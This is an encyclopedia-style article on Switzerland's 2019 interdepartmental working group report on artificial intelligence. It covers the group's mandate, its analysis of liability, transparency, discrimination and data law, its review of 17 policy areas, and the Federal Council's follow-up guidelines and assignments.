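# Switzerland's 2019 interdepartmental working group report on artificial intelligence

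## The working group: its mandate, members and starting assumptions, 2018–2019

A working group of Swiss federal officials, led by the State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation (SERI, in German SBFI), submitted the report *Challenges of artificial intelligence* to the national government in December 2019. The group concluded that Switzerland's general law was adequate for the artificial intelligence (AI) of the time and that the authorities should look for any necessary changes field by field. It added that fast technical progress could soon change this conclusion. The full German text, SBFI's *Herausforderungen der künstlichen Intelligenz*, is 115 pages long.

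Switzerland's national government, the Federal Council, has seven members who decide together and who each head one of the seven federal departments, the Swiss equivalent of ministries. The specialists work in the departments' offices. SERI belongs to the Federal Department of Economic Affairs, Education and Research, and the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) belongs to the department for environment, transport, energy and communications, known as DETEC. The Federal Chancellery, the Council's staff office, explained in its volume of departmental objectives for 2019 that departments set their own goals within the Council's framework and may add to the list. A subject like AI, which touches all seven departments, therefore needs a lead office or a joint group, and in 2018 the Council chose to have both.

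When such a group delivers a report, the Council usually "takes note" of it, meaning that it has received and considered the text. This does not turn the recommendations into policy, and what happens next depends on separate decisions. On 5 September 2018, the Council took note of an expert group's final report on data processing and data security. It then told DETEC to analyse the 51 recommendations by mid-2019 and propose follow-up work, according to DETEC's *Rapport sur les recommandations du groupe d'experts*. The Council likewise took note of the AI report on 13 December 2019 and asked for further work in four areas, according to the Zurich Hub for Ethics and Technology's *Swiss strategy on AI development a positive step forward*, but the findings formally remained those of the officials who wrote the report.

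### The mandate of September 2018

The order to set up the group also dates from 5 September 2018, when the Council adopted a new version of "Digital Switzerland", its general strategy for digitalisation, to replace the 2016 one. AI was among the new themes, alongside support for "smart cities" and closer dialogue with the cantons, Switzerland's constituent states. The Federal Council's press release, *New guidelines for digital Switzerland* (2018), names SERI as the lead and lists the group's tasks. The group was to help officials exchange knowledge and opinions on AI and to coordinate Switzerland's positions in international bodies. By autumn 2019 it was also to give the Council an overview of existing measures, an assessment of new areas for action, and thoughts on the transparent and responsible use of AI.

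The working group described exchange and coordination as its primary job and the report as an additional task. The Council wanted a stocktaking based on existing scientific knowledge and did not ask for a draft law or new research.

Before the group first met, the Council had already given it a preference for enabling AI and a list of safeguards. In the same decision, the Council said that the central concern was good framework conditions, so that AI could create economic and social value and strengthen Switzerland's competitiveness. It also said that algorithmic decision systems should be transparent and open to checking, that someone should be clearly responsible for them, and that they should respect Swiss laws and values.

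### Members and working method

Sixteen people sat on the group, and every department had at least one of them.

| Department | Members and their offices |
|---|---|
| Economic Affairs, Education and Research | Gregor Haefliger (chair), Christian Busch (project lead), Daniel Egloff and Philipp Langer, all SERI; Eric Scheidegger, State Secretariat for Economic Affairs; Verena Weber, general secretariat |
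| Environment, Transport, Energy and Communications | Thomas Schneider and Michael Stämpfli, OFCOM; Marcel Buffat, general secretariat |
| Finance | Arié Malz, general secretariat; Thomas Luder, State Secretariat for International Finance; Peter Schwaar, Federal Customs Administration |
| Foreign Affairs | Jon Fanzun |
| Home Affairs | Bertrand Loison, Federal Statistical Office |
| Justice and Police | Michael Schöll, Federal Office of Justice |
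| Defence, Civil Protection and Sport | Albert Blarer, armasuisse (the procurement office for the armed forces) |

The economic department supplied six of the sixteen members, four of them from SERI. The Federal Office of Justice, which drafts much of the country's general legislation, had one seat. None of the listed members came from the office of the Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner.

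The group's sixteen members wrote part of the report themselves, picked out 17 policy areas and left each to the office already in charge of it. Where an office's work on its subject was already well advanced, the group relied on that work. For other subjects, it set up seven larger interdepartmental project groups, which consulted outside experts from research and business. Each chapter on a policy area explains why AI matters in the field, sets out the difficulties, lists what the federal government and others are already doing, and then judges whether that is enough. This method brought in people who knew the rules of their field, but it also meant that offices were often judging whether their own efforts were sufficient.

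Four of the project groups' reports are on SERI's web page *Artificial intelligence in the ERI sector*. They deal with international bodies, media and the public, automated mobility, and cybersecurity and security policy. The first, SBFI's *Internationale Gremien und künstliche Intelligenz* (15 August 2019), gives a good idea of the work. It covers the United Nations, the OECD, the European Union, the Council of Europe and several technical bodies, and notes what Switzerland was doing in most of them. It argues that multilateral rule-making was too slow for AI and that much of the expertise sat inside large technology companies. It also argues that international cooperation mattered more because a small state would find it increasingly hard to enforce its own rules. The report notes that the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg, had announced in February 2019 that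 it would look into a legally binding instrument on AI.

The Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW) produced two further reports, one on industry and services and one on science and research. SATW's *Switzerland is in a good starting position* names the experts involved, who include people from ABB, Siemens, Microsoft, Swiss Re and PwC, and researchers from the two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and from the AI institutes Idiap and IDSIA. The lists include no consumer organisations or trade unions, which is less surprising for the report on research than for the one on industry and services.

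### A good starting position in research

The group described Switzerland as well placed in AI research and development and supported this with a chapter of statistics. For AI papers from 2011 to 2015, Switzerland had the highest field-weighted citation impact in the world, at 2.71. This measure compares how often other researchers cite a country's papers with the average for the discipline, which counts as 1. Singapore followed with 2.24 and Hong Kong with 2.00, while the United States scored 1.79. Switzerland ranked third in 2018, behind Israel and the United States, for "world-class" AI patents per million inhabitants, meaning patents in the top tenth of a technology, judged by market coverage and by citations in other patents.

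Both figures favour a small country with strong universities. In absolute terms, Switzerland produced 1,685 AI papers in those five years, against 25,471 from the United States and more than 41,000 from China, and it accounted for 0.4 per cent of AI patent applications worldwide. The group itself called the volume of Swiss AI research slightly below average even after adjusting for population, and it reported that the country had lost ground in handling large volumes of data and in connecting devices. The citation figures were also dated. The newest papers they covered were four years old when the report appeared, and the group stressed throughout that the field was moving fast.

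Some of Switzerland's leading AI specialists wanted a national AI strategy. In SATW's *Führende Fachleute geben Empfehlungen für eine Schweizer Strategie zur Künstlichen Intelligenz ab* (2019), a press release of 25 October, they called for more intensive use of AI and for national data platforms, and warned that Switzerland could otherwise fall behind. The working group acknowledged that other countries had national AI strategies, but it preferred Switzerland's usual approach of leaving research and innovation policy to many autonomous actors, with coordination where needed. It saw no reason to make an exception for AI, though it did recommend that the Council adopt common guidelines.

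### Features in place of a definition

The group deliberately chose not to define AI. No definition is generally accepted. Most refer to human intelligence, which itself has no agreed definition, and narrower ones that mention perception or learning use terms that are also hard to define.

The group also argued, on practical grounds, that comparing machines with people gives a false picture of what the machines can do. As early as the 1960s, test subjects briefly took simple chat programs for humans. In May 2018 Google demonstrated a telephone assistant that added pauses and an occasional "hmm" to sound like a person. Errors can be just as misleading. The group reproduced a well-known test in which an image classifier recognised a panda but, after researchers added a disturbance too small for people to notice, labelled the picture a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence.

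Defining AI by particular uses also fails. A thermostat shows a sort of intelligent behaviour. Banks can assess loans with older statistical methods. Chess computers once counted as AI, but most people no longer think of them that way.

So the officials described AI through six "structural elements", which they compiled from the scientific literature and discussed with experts whom swissuniversities, the association of Swiss higher education institutions, had suggested. Four of these are capabilities:

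- **Analysing complex data.** AI systems can work with data of a volume and complexity that defeat other technologies, including images and speech. A single result may draw on thousands or even millions of input values.
- **Predicting.** The output of a system that learns from data is at bottom a statistical prediction, which can then support a decision. The group's example is a scan that shows a growth in the liver: the system estimates a 66.6 per cent chance that it is benign and a 33.3 per cent chance that it is malignant. Whether to operate is another matter, because the doctor must weigh what follows from acting and from waiting.
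- **Imitating human abilities.** AI systems can reproduce skills that people associate with human thought and perception, such as recognising faces or translating.
- **Acting largely autonomously.** A system can go from perceiving its surroundings to acting on them without a person in between.

The other two elements are weaknesses: opacity and bias. With many of the most successful methods, nobody can reconstruct how the system reached a result. Saying that the result depends on a thousand individually weighted inputs would be technically correct but would not help the user much. Bias is systematic error that a system picks up from its data or its design. Some image classifiers, for example, labelled a picture "train" because it contained rails, and Amazon gave up a recruitment tool after finding that it favoured men because the data it had learned from were skewed. The group distinguished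 statistical bias from prejudice. A system that continues a historical pattern in lending may be making no technical mistake, in which case the problem is legal.

None of the six elements alone is enough to identify AI. The group remarked that a toaster with a sensor would qualify if autonomy were the only test. Each element also appears in other technologies, and systems show them to different degrees. The group saw the novelty in their combination, which makes possible things like fully automated vehicles.

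This description of AI shifts attention to what people do with it. Opacity hardly matters when software recommends a song, but it restricts a suspect's basic rights when software estimates whether that person will reoffend. The group therefore treated AI technologies as tools whose use is the user's responsibility. It held that any need for federal action must follow from the present or foreseeable effects of particular applications.

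The choice suited a survey by policy field, which doesn't need an exact definition of AI. A statute on AI would need one, because courts and companies would have to know which systems it covered. But a review that starts from applications will tend to reach some decisions late, such as which data a developer trains a model on, because they come before anyone has settled on a use.

### The technical premise

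The group based its view of the technology on a distinction between machine learning and AI systems. Machine learning is software that finds patterns in data and uses them to make predictions. The group considered it an increasingly universal technology, but one limited to recognising patterns and making simple predictions. It used "AI system" to mean a system that solves a complex problem by splitting it into many simple prediction tasks and giving each to a machine-learning component.

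The working group therefore assumed that each AI system of the day was specific to one context of application. It also assumed that the knowledge of that context that developers need to combine the components into a complete solution would not be automated "auf absehbare Zeit" (for the foreseeable future) and would still require considerable human input. One reason was that there was too little data to learn a correct model for most practical problems, and error rates would be too high.

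Automated driving is an example of what the group had in mind. One component reads a speed-limit sign, another detects a slower vehicle ahead, and a third estimates the probability that this vehicle will turn right. Together they make the car drive below the speed limit. People still design the combination, decide to use the system in place of a human decision-maker, and determine when and how someone checks its results.

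The experts whom the group consulted agreed that AI was "narrow" in this sense, though capable of some generalisation. Everyone also agreed that a general artificial intelligence, able to handle as wide a range of problems as a person can, did not exist. Whether and when it might arrive was disputed, and the group did not take a side. The group called its description of AI a snapshot that it might have to revise as AI developed.

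The premise that every system belongs to one context mattered for how the federal administration divided its work. If it holds, each system clearly falls to a particular office, as diagnostic software does to the health authorities and a self-driving car to the Federal Roads Office. No office is obviously responsible for a general-purpose chatbot of the kind that reached a mass public from late 2022.

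## What the report found about existing Swiss law

Chapter 4 of SBFI's report contains most of the working group's argument that general Swiss law is adequate. It starts from the principles of federal technology policy and then pairs each technical problem with a legal one: autonomy with liability, opacity with transparency, bias with discrimination, and the need for data with data protection and data access.

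### Seven principles from earlier policy

The group took its principles from earlier government papers, including a 2014 report on industrial policy and a report on the law of blockchain. None of them was specific to AI.

1. The state provides good conditions for innovation and leaves the choice of technology to companies and individuals.
2. Officials judge a technology by its applications. They mainly remove obstacles to its use, but they also limit harmful effects.
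3. The law is technology-neutral. It treats comparable activities and risks alike wherever this is possible and sensible, and it allows exceptions.
4. In the private economy, the state intervenes only because of a market failure or another overriding public interest.
5. Private parties may use AI without special permission, but they must obey all existing law.
6. Fundamental and human rights deserve special attention, and the state must make sure that they also take effect between private parties where they are suited to this.
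7. Authorities may use AI, even in decisions about a person's legal position, if legislation provides the necessary basis for that use, including its technical form.

The group supported technology-neutral rules because they are flexible, don't favour one competitor over another, and are less affected when legislation lags behind technology. A neutral rule on lending, for example, would apply whether the decision was made by a clerk with a spreadsheet or by a neural network.

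The fourth and sixth principles are in tension. The fourth creates a presumption against regulating private companies, while the sixth requires lawmakers to act when AI affects fundamental rights or existing law proves inadequate. The group wrote that AI can affect practically all fundamental rights. Chapter 4 doesn't establish which principle takes precedence. In practice, anyone who wants new rules for companies has to show that there is a problem, and an authority that wants to use AI must show a legal basis for doing so.

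### Liability for autonomous systems

Swiss liability law consists largely of general rules, and the group argued that these already cover robots. The law treats a robot as a thing. Only a human being or a legal person, such as a company, can be liable, and only for their own acts or omissions, even if the robot was running unsupervised. The group thought that machines could hardly meet the conditions for responsibility, because they seemed unable to act with intent or negligence or to develop a capacity for judgement. Criminal law similarly treats someone who commits an offence with a robot as if they had used any other object.

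The group had rather thin evidence that these rules were sufficient. It relied on the Federal Council's answers to parliament, for instance on self-driving vehicles, in which the Council said that no gaps in responsibility had appeared so far. But few autonomous machines were in use in 2019, so there had been little opportunity for a gap to appear.

The group expected the question of special rules to come up eventually. When motor vehicles, nuclear power and genetically modified organisms brought new dangers, Swiss lawmakers responded each time with strict liability, which makes a particular person pay for damage regardless of fault. The principle is that whoever profits from a technology should also bear its risks.

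Four months later, Christen, Mader and colleagues (2020) examined the liability rules in much more detail in *Wenn Algorithmen für uns entscheiden*, a study for TA-SWISS, the Swiss foundation for technology assessment. Under the general rule in the Code of Obligations, people are liable for damage they cause unlawfully and through fault, which usually means taking less care than an average careful person would have. A developer isn't careless merely because a learning system acts in situations nobody programmed it for. An operator doesn't have to watch the system constantly either, since such a duty would amount to a ban. An AI system can therefore cause damage without anyone being at fault.

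Strict liability solves this problem on the roads. The keeper of a car is liable for damage that its operation causes and must carry insurance, so a pedestrian injured by a self-driving car has a claim even if a software fault caused the accident. Similar rules apply to drones.

Elsewhere, the victim may have to rely on the Product Liability Act, in which Christen and colleagues found several uncertainties. Lawyers disagree about whether software counts as a product if it isn't built into a physical object. Manufacturers can escape liability by showing that the product had no defect when they put it on the market, but lawyers disagree about whether this defence works for a system that later makes a bad decision on its own. The Act covers personal injury, and damage above 900 francs to property in private use. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, or damage an industrial robot does to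 other machines in a factory. Reformers twice drafted a general strict liability for especially dangerous activities, but neither draft became law.

The finding that there was no gap is thus convincing for cars, and much less so for software that causes a financial loss.

### Opacity and the automated speeding fine

The group's analysis of transparency relied heavily on a complete revision of the Data Protection Act, which the Federal Council had proposed in September 2017 and parliament was still debating when the group finished its work. The Act then in force had no rules on automated individual decisions, which are based solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or other significant effects on a person.

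Under the draft, anyone who made such an automated decision would have to inform the person affected. On request, that person could state their view and have a human review the decision. People who asked for access to their data would also learn that a decision had been automated and what logic it followed. If planned processing might pose a high risk to someone's personality or fundamental rights, the organisation responsible would have to assess the impact beforehand.

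The group illustrated this with a speeding fine. A camera photographs the number plate and the driver, software looks up the vehicle in the register and identifies the driver by facial recognition, and the system issues the fine without anyone checking it. If an official independently assesses each case and may depart from the software's result, the group considered this human intervention, and the special rules do not apply.

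| Duty | Fully automated fine | Official reviews each case |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the driver that the decision was automated | Yes | No |
| Let the driver respond and demand human review under the draft Act | Yes | No |
| Disclose the logic of the automated decision on request | Yes | No |
| Assess the impact beforehand if the risk is high | Yes | Yes |
| Have a basis in a formal statute for profiling or serious interference with fundamental rights | Yes | Yes |
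| Give reasons for the decision under the constitution | Yes | Yes |

The duty to give reasons follows from the constitutional right to be heard. In the group's view, if an authority bases a decision on AI, it must be clear from the system which information and criteria it used, which assumptions it made and which factors were decisive. An authority could hardly meet this standard with a system whose results nobody can reconstruct, so the constitution restricts opaque AI in government more than the draft Act did. The official reviewing the decision must also actually assess the case, and just clicking "confirm" is not enough.

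The example is slightly awkward, because cantonal authorities normally impose speeding fines and the federal Data Protection Act binds only private parties and federal bodies. The constitutional duty to give reasons also binds the cantons, but not private companies such as banks and insurers. If an employee of a private company genuinely reviews the software's recommendation, the customer loses the special rights in the draft and has no constitutional right to reasons.

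Parliament passed the revised Act on 25 September 2020, and it took effect on 1 September 2023. The final text largely keeps the duties the group described. Article 21 covers information, the right to respond and human review, and Article 25 covers the logic of the decision. Federal bodies must also label automated decisions as such. A private individual who deliberately fails to inform the person affected can be fined up to 250,000 francs.

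Article 21 exempts companies from these rules if the decision concerns a contract and they grant what the person asked for, or if the person has expressly agreed to an automated decision. The second exception could weaken the protection considerably if companies put the consent into their application forms. Christen and colleagues report that critics have made a similar objection to the consent exception in the European Union's data protection regulation, calling it utopian to expect informed consent to the decision processes of complex AI.

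The EU regulation prohibits automated decisions in principle but allows exceptions. The Swiss draft only required that people be informed and given a chance to respond. Christen and colleagues thought this was right, although they noted that people generally couldn't contest the decision itself if a private party had made it. They also reported doubts about how much an explanation can achieve, because it may be technically impossible to trace a decision through a deep neural network, and people often supply reasons for their own decisions only afterwards. The working group added that making a system easier to understand can make it perform worse, which would be undesirable in medical diagnosis.

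The OECD's May 2019 recommendation on AI calls for telling people when they are dealing with an AI system. Swiss law had no specific duty to do so, but the group thought the Federal Act against Unfair Competition could apply if a company let customers mistake a chatbot for a person. Officials would investigate only after a concrete complaint, which is a weakness because a customer who never notices the chatbot won't complain. Christen and colleagues proposed "transparency on demand", which would let consumer organisations, journalists and researchers check for signs of trouble. They also warned that consumer organisations often lack the money and expertise to enforce unfair competition law, for example against misleading AI certificates.

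### Bias and the lender

The working group used Swiss law's existing distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means basing a decision on someone's membership of a group that has suffered discrimination in the past. Indirect discrimination means using an apparently neutral factor that puts such a group at a disadvantage. For instance, an employer who penalises part-time work disadvantages women in particular.

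AI makes indirect discrimination harder to avoid. Even if an employer leaves pregnancy off an application form, software may infer it from other data. AI can also perpetuate bias in past decisions. If the police have concentrated on neighbourhoods with many migrants, they will have made more arrests there, and a system that learns from those arrests will direct them there again. Fairness is hard to program because it has several meanings. Developers could give men and women the same chance of a positive assessment, or ensure that the system wrongly rejects well-qualified men and women at the same rate. The group noted that some requirements of accuracy and fairness are mathematically incompatible.

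The report's main example of an existing law that covers discrimination by algorithms was the Gender Equality Act, which prohibits sex discrimination in hiring and employment by public and private employers. The act applies whether a manager or an algorithm selects the candidates. The working group added that the new data protection rules could help prevent or correct discrimination, since they would let a person object and ask for human review.

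The working group gave an example of a new kind of discrimination. A system finds that 80 per cent of a neighbourhood's residents pay their bills late, and a company then refuses credit to everyone who lives there, including the 20 per cent who pay on time. The group did not say which law would help the residents who pay on time.

The Gender Equality Act does not apply, because the case concerns neither sex nor employment. The constitution prohibits discrimination based on an open-ended list of characteristics, but as Christen and colleagues explain, this prohibition does not directly bind private parties, except for the right to equal pay. The constitution also requires the authorities to give effect to fundamental rights between private parties where those rights are suited to it, but only a few statutes do so for discrimination. A lender is otherwise largely free to choose its customers.

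If most of the residents belong to an ethnic minority, the case changes somewhat, because the address then works as a proxy for origin. Criminal law prohibits refusing someone a service that is open to the public because of their race, ethnic origin or religion. But the offence requires intent, which is hard to prove against a company that only followed a statistical pattern. The Civil Code's general protection of personality might support a claim in a serious case, but it contains no rule on equal access to credit.

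That leaves data protection law. Under the Act as passed, if a fully automated system turns down a reliable payer, the lender must tell the applicant that the decision was automated. The applicant may then present a clean payment record and ask for a person to review the case. The exception for contracts doesn't apply, because the lender has refused the request. But the reviewer may still refuse after seeing the record, and applicants don't have these rights if they agreed to automation beforehand or if a loan officer reviewed the refusal from the start. The other 20 per cent therefore get at most a second review, and have no right to equal treatment.

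Christen and colleagues doubted that data protection was the right tool against discrimination. They expected private use of AI to regularly raise the question of whether lawmakers had to act.

### Data, copyright and inventions

AI also blurs the line between personal and other data, a distinction on which data protection law depends. A system can combine several harmless records to work out something private about an identifiable person. The group asked whether rules for particular sectors, or technical solutions, might deal with this better than another general revision of the law. It also saw little room for a purely Swiss approach, because rules that differed too much from the EU's could obstruct the flow of data between Switzerland and the EU.

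Copyright poses a more immediate problem for developers. They usually have to copy data to train a system, and copying a protected text or image without permission is in principle an infringement. The group called this a potentially considerable obstacle. It pointed to the revision of the Copyright Act, which took effect in April 2020 and allows such copying for scientific research. The exception does not cover companies that train commercial products outside research.

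The prevailing view was that only a human being, or possibly a legal person, depending on the interpretation, could be an inventor under Swiss patent law. An AI system could not, because it has no legal capacity. According to section 6.17 of SBFI's report, there is no urgent need to change intellectual property law, and authorities and courts can be trusted to develop its open terms. The section also raises the possibility that Switzerland might need a different system if nobody can tell any longer whether a person or a machine created something, because the tests of "intellectual creation" and "inventive step" would then stop working.

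### How firm the finding was

The working group makes stronger claims in its summary than in its analysis. According to the summary, existing law limits the use of AI, including where AI discriminates, and compliance with the law guarantees responsible use. According to chapter 4, Swiss law makes it possible to counter discrimination to some extent ("in gewissem Rahmen"). The lender example supports the more cautious wording in chapter 4.

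In an interpellation, a formal question that the Federal Council has to answer, member of parliament Edith Graf-Litscher asked how the Council made sure that AI did not discriminate. According to datenrecht.ch's *Interpellation Graf-Litscher (19.4462)*, the Council replied that existing law applied in principle to discrimination by AI systems. It named the Gender Equality Act and the draft Data Protection Act, which were also the working group's two best examples. It promised to watch developments closely and to take measures if the law proved insufficient. The reply did not address private discrimination outside employment, where protection was weakest.

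Christen and colleagues agreed with the group on the larger question of a general AI law. They called such a law pointless given the huge range of applications, and warned that rules against vague risks would miss the real problems. The two projects exchanged information while they were working, so their conclusions are not entirely independent. Switzerland still has no overarching AI legislation, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Artificial intelligence*, although the government has since examined the question again.

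The working group treated its finding as provisional because technology was progressing quickly. In section 6.15, it wrote that AI could call into question a basic premise of the constitutional state, that human beings decide and act. If existing law proved inadequate, the Federal Council would take the necessary measures and look to solutions such as the laws on human research and genetic testing. The section sets no date for checking whether the law was still adequate.

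## The review of 17 policy areas and the follow-up work

The working group examined field-specific rules separately from the general law. Chapter 6 of SBFI's report covers 17 policy areas. The office responsible for each area ended its assessment with one or more action areas, stating for each the planned work, who would do it and whether additional action was needed. The offices listed 37 action areas and saw a need for additional action in three.

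| Policy area | Lead | Action areas | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| International bodies | OFCOM, Foreign Affairs | 3 | 0 |
| The EU's Digital Europe Programme | SERI | 1 | 0 |
| Labour market | State Secretariat for Economic Affairs | 1 | 0 |
| Industry and services | State Secretariat for Economic Affairs | 1 | 0 |
| Education | SERI, cantons | 2 | 0 |
| Science and research | SERI | 1 | 0 |
| Cybersecurity and security policy | Defence, Foreign Affairs, others | 4 | 0 |
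| Media and the public | OFCOM, Federal Chancellery, Foreign Affairs | 2 | 1 |
| Automated mobility | Roads and transport offices, others | 4 | 0 |
| Health | Public health office, Swissmedic | 2 | 0 |
| Finance | Finance department | 3 | 0 |
| Agriculture | Agriculture office | 1 | 0 |
| Energy, climate and environment | Energy and environment offices | 2 | 0 |
| Public administration | Federal IT Steering Unit, Statistical Office, others | 4 | 1 |
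| General legal framework | Foreign Affairs | 2 | 1 |
| Courts | Office of Justice, Foreign Affairs | 1 | 0 |
| Data and intellectual property | OFCOM, Office of Justice, others | 3 | 0 |

A "no" meant that the office in charge could do the work with its existing powers and procedures, even if the law might still have to change. The answer for AI in the administration was "no", for example, although the Federal IT Steering Unit expected that legal changes would be needed in the medium to long term. The answer was also "no" where the finance and defence departments planned to study whether Switzerland needed a national testing facility for AI. The working group wrote that many fields still had a great need for clarification and adaptation. ZHET, the Zurich Hub for Ethics and Technology, gave mobility, security policy, and science and technology as examples of fields that needed adaptations,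 although the answer was "no" for every action area in those fields.

The ratio of 34 to 3 therefore shows how rarely the offices thought they needed a new order from the Federal Council. It doesn't reliably measure how well prepared each field was, because an office that answered "yes" was conceding that its existing work fell short.

Financial firms must document why they recommend an investment and give the client those reasons. The finance department recognised that complex AI models might make this impossible. It also recognised that fraudsters might one day alter data imperceptibly so that a bank's software approved unjustified loans or transfers. The department gave all three of its action areas the status "implementation", but the work consisted of following developments, and the department saw no need for new rules.

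Outside experts did not necessarily call for further action. SATW drafted the chapters on industry and research with such experts, and both chapters concluded that no further action was needed. However, the experts came largely from the companies and universities concerned. Other conclusions depended on forecasts. The State Secretariat for Economic Affairs expected AI to change the labour market gradually, as part of a shift already under way, and planned only to monitor the change.

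### Automated vehicles

Software that follows only fixed rules cannot react to unexpected events in complex traffic, such as at a city-centre junction with trams, cyclists and pedestrians. Automated vehicles therefore need components that learn. Their safety also depends on the network around them, including other technical systems and the way people operate them, so testing the vehicle alone isn't enough. The project group on mobility noted that it was still undecided how the state and private companies would share responsibility for approving vehicles and protecting them against cyberattacks.

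The Federal Roads Office and the Federal Office of Transport planned to grant permits for automated driving, partly to help the public accept it, and to use what they learned in practice to revise the Road Traffic Act and the Railways Act. All the offices in DETEC would coordinate their approval procedures.

The two offices also had to work out how many errors to tolerate. The project group asked whether society should allow software the same margin of error as human drivers. It called the question largely undecided and politically difficult, and did not suggest a standard. An approval authority would have to decide whether to accept automated cars that might cause fewer accidents overall but still make mistakes that an attentive driver would not.

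The group had a more definite plan for data. It wanted mandatory data exchange between all road users and the infrastructure, with a traffic data platform and a digital map of the whole Swiss transport network. Such data can record almost everything people do when they travel. The group wrote that society had to negotiate the limits and could not leave them to the market. It also left open how far the state may use the data to enforce traffic law. A separate action area dealt with data protection and involved the federal commissioner.

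The answer is "no" for all four action areas, even though the group said that public authorities would have to commit additional resources to keep up. In this field the answer is fairly convincing, because the offices had identified the legislation they wanted to revise and one department held most of the responsibility.

### Courts

The officials' main worry about AI in the courts was software that predicts the outcome of a case from earlier judgments. Such software could keep case law from developing by leaving little room for new interpretations. If someone used the predictions to monitor judges, the judges would have to justify their decisions against the output of an inexact technology. This pressure could infringe the constitutional right to an independent and impartial court.

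Predictions could also keep people out of court. Calculated odds seem objective, so they carry weight with the parties and possibly with the judges. The officials compared two rules. One rejects every case with less than a 50 per cent chance of success, and the other rejects a case only if its chances seem considerably smaller than the risk of losing. A case with a 45 per cent chance fails under the first rule but could well pass under the second, so a simple numerical cut-off would reject more cases. People without means could lose free legal aid, which the state refuses in hopeless cases. The officials thought people with too much money to count as needy would be particularly affected.

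The Council of Europe's 2018 ethics charter for courts allows judgments to be predicted if strict methodological precautions are taken, but requires further scientific study before predictions are used to monitor judges. The Swiss officials added that either a court must be able to depart from a machine's conclusion or a person must be able to review the decision.

Despite these risks, the only action area was to observe developments. One likely reason is that the authorities had no concrete plans for AI in Justitia 4.0, the national project to digitise court files. An authority that wanted to use such software would have to examine in each case whether it affected the parties' rights and needed a special legal basis.

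This is a reasonable safeguard against careless use by a court. It doesn't cover a company that finances lawsuits and uses the same software to choose which ones to support, or an insurer that adjusts its premiums to the predicted risk. The officials mentioned both uses and wrote that the state must ensure that AI and economic pressure do not in practice deny people access to justice, but they proposed nothing for either.

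### Intermediaries

Intermediaries are search engines, social networks and similar services that select and distribute content made by others. In a 2017 report on social media, the Federal Council decided against further regulation for the time being. It recognised that false news and automated accounts could influence democratic opinion, but it found the situation too unclear to say whether the state should act. It relied on the industry to regulate itself and promised to watch developments.

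Two years later, the project group on media, which OFCOM led together with others, reopened the question. Swiss newspapers and broadcasters follow a public code of conduct, and broadcasters must also obey the Radio and Television Act. Intermediaries influence public opinion too, but they select content by rules that are neither journalistic nor transparent. The group listed several dangers:

- Personalised selection may keep showing people similar content.
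- Automatic filters may delete lawful posts.
- Anonymous political advertisements can target small groups of voters.
- Outsiders can use automated accounts to amplify their own views or make opposing ones harder to find.

The group was cautious about how much harm social media had done. It rejected the assumption that false information on social media immediately changes how people vote. Studies suggested that social media, if anything, increased the diversity of debate, and there was no solid evidence of "filter bubbles". The group based its case for further work on what intermediaries could do, their growing use and their generally commercial aims. It also pointed to Germany, France and the United Kingdom, which had passed or were planning new rules, and asked for a report on possible Swiss measures.

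The offices recommended a further study of the platforms, where the evidence of harm was disputed, but only observation of AI in the courts, where they had named specific constitutional rights at risk. This makes some sense, because millions of people already used the platforms, while Swiss courts had no firm plans for AI. But the offices clearly did not rank the fields by how serious the risks were.

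### The four assignments of December 2019

The Federal Council gave four specific assignments when it took note of the report. Three followed from the three "yes" answers. The fourth, for strategic guidelines, came from the working group's view that the federal government needed a common approach to AI, not from any of the 37 action areas.

| Assignment | Lead | Deadline | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
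| Strategic guidelines on AI | SERI with OFCOM | Spring 2020 | Council adopted them in November 2020 |
| Report on how international AI rules arise | Foreign Affairs | End of 2020 | Council decision on 13 April 2022 |
| Report on intermediaries | OFCOM with the Federal Chancellery | Spring 2021 | Report in November 2021, consultation on a draft law from October 2025 |
| Study of a competence network for the administration | Federal IT Steering Unit with the Statistical Office | None | Network began in 2022 |

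All three assignments with a deadline finished late. The one on intermediaries went furthest towards legislation. The Federal Council moved from self-regulation in 2017 to a draft law on large communication platforms and search engines in 2025.

The guidelines apply to the federal administration and to outside bodies that perform federal tasks. OFCOM's *Monitoring of the "Artificial Intelligence" Guidelines for the Confederation* (2022) summarises the seven as follows:

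1. **People first.** The dignity and well-being of the individual and the common good take priority, with particular attention to fundamental rights and data protection.
2. **Good conditions for AI.** The federal government provides the best possible regulatory conditions, so that Switzerland can become a leading location for AI research, use and business.
3. **Transparency, traceability and explainability.** People should be able to recognise clearly when a decision process uses AI.
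4. **Accountability.** Liability must be clear, and nobody may delegate responsibility to a machine.
5. **Safety.** Systems must be safe, robust and resilient, and must not be open to misuse.
6. **Active part in global governance.** Switzerland helps to develop international standards in line with its interests and values.
7. **Involvement of all stakeholders.** Switzerland works to include all relevant national and international groups in political decisions on AI.

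In the third quarter of 2022, OFCOM surveyed federal employees who worked on AI about the guidelines. It received 50 responses, 14 of them on behalf of whole agencies. A large majority of respondents knew of the guidelines, which is unsurprising in a survey of specialists. Only about half actively used them, which OFCOM attributed to the small number of AI projects. It found that the vast majority of people directly involved with AI applied the guidelines, especially the one on transparency.

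In one project, the authorities were considering using AI in a system that helps determine whether someone counts as employed or self-employed for social insurance. They planned to disclose the main criteria to users, and the compensation office would still make the final decision.

Most respondents saw no need for amendments, and OFCOM agreed. Some nevertheless found the guidelines abstract and suggested a checklist or questionnaire for assessing risks. They pointed out that traceability is very hard to achieve with deep learning, the method behind many modern AI systems. One noted that the guidelines had no binding elements or penalties, and another that they did not apply to private companies or researchers. OFCOM thought the general wording kept the guidelines up to date but could make them difficult to apply. The survey predates the mass use of general-purpose chatbots, so it can't show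 whether the guidelines work for them. OFCOM planned a second evaluation for 2024.

The report on international rules was meant to clarify a field in which companies, technical bodies and international organisations were all writing principles for AI. The Foreign Affairs department had to examine how such rules arise, whether they create international law and what position Switzerland should take. The project group on international bodies had warned in SBFI's report of August 2019 that standard-setting led by global technology companies lacked democratic legitimacy. In September 2022, five months after its decision on the report on international rules, the Federal Council adopted a mandate for negotiating the Council of Europe AI convention.

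The competence network was meant to address a shortage of expertise. In March 2019 the federal administration had seven known AI projects: four at the Statistical Office, two at the customs administration and one at the migration office, which was testing software that assigned asylum seekers to cantons according to their job prospects. None was ready for broad use. The IT Steering Unit thought that building expertise separately in each office would not work, and recommended examining a shared advisory body.

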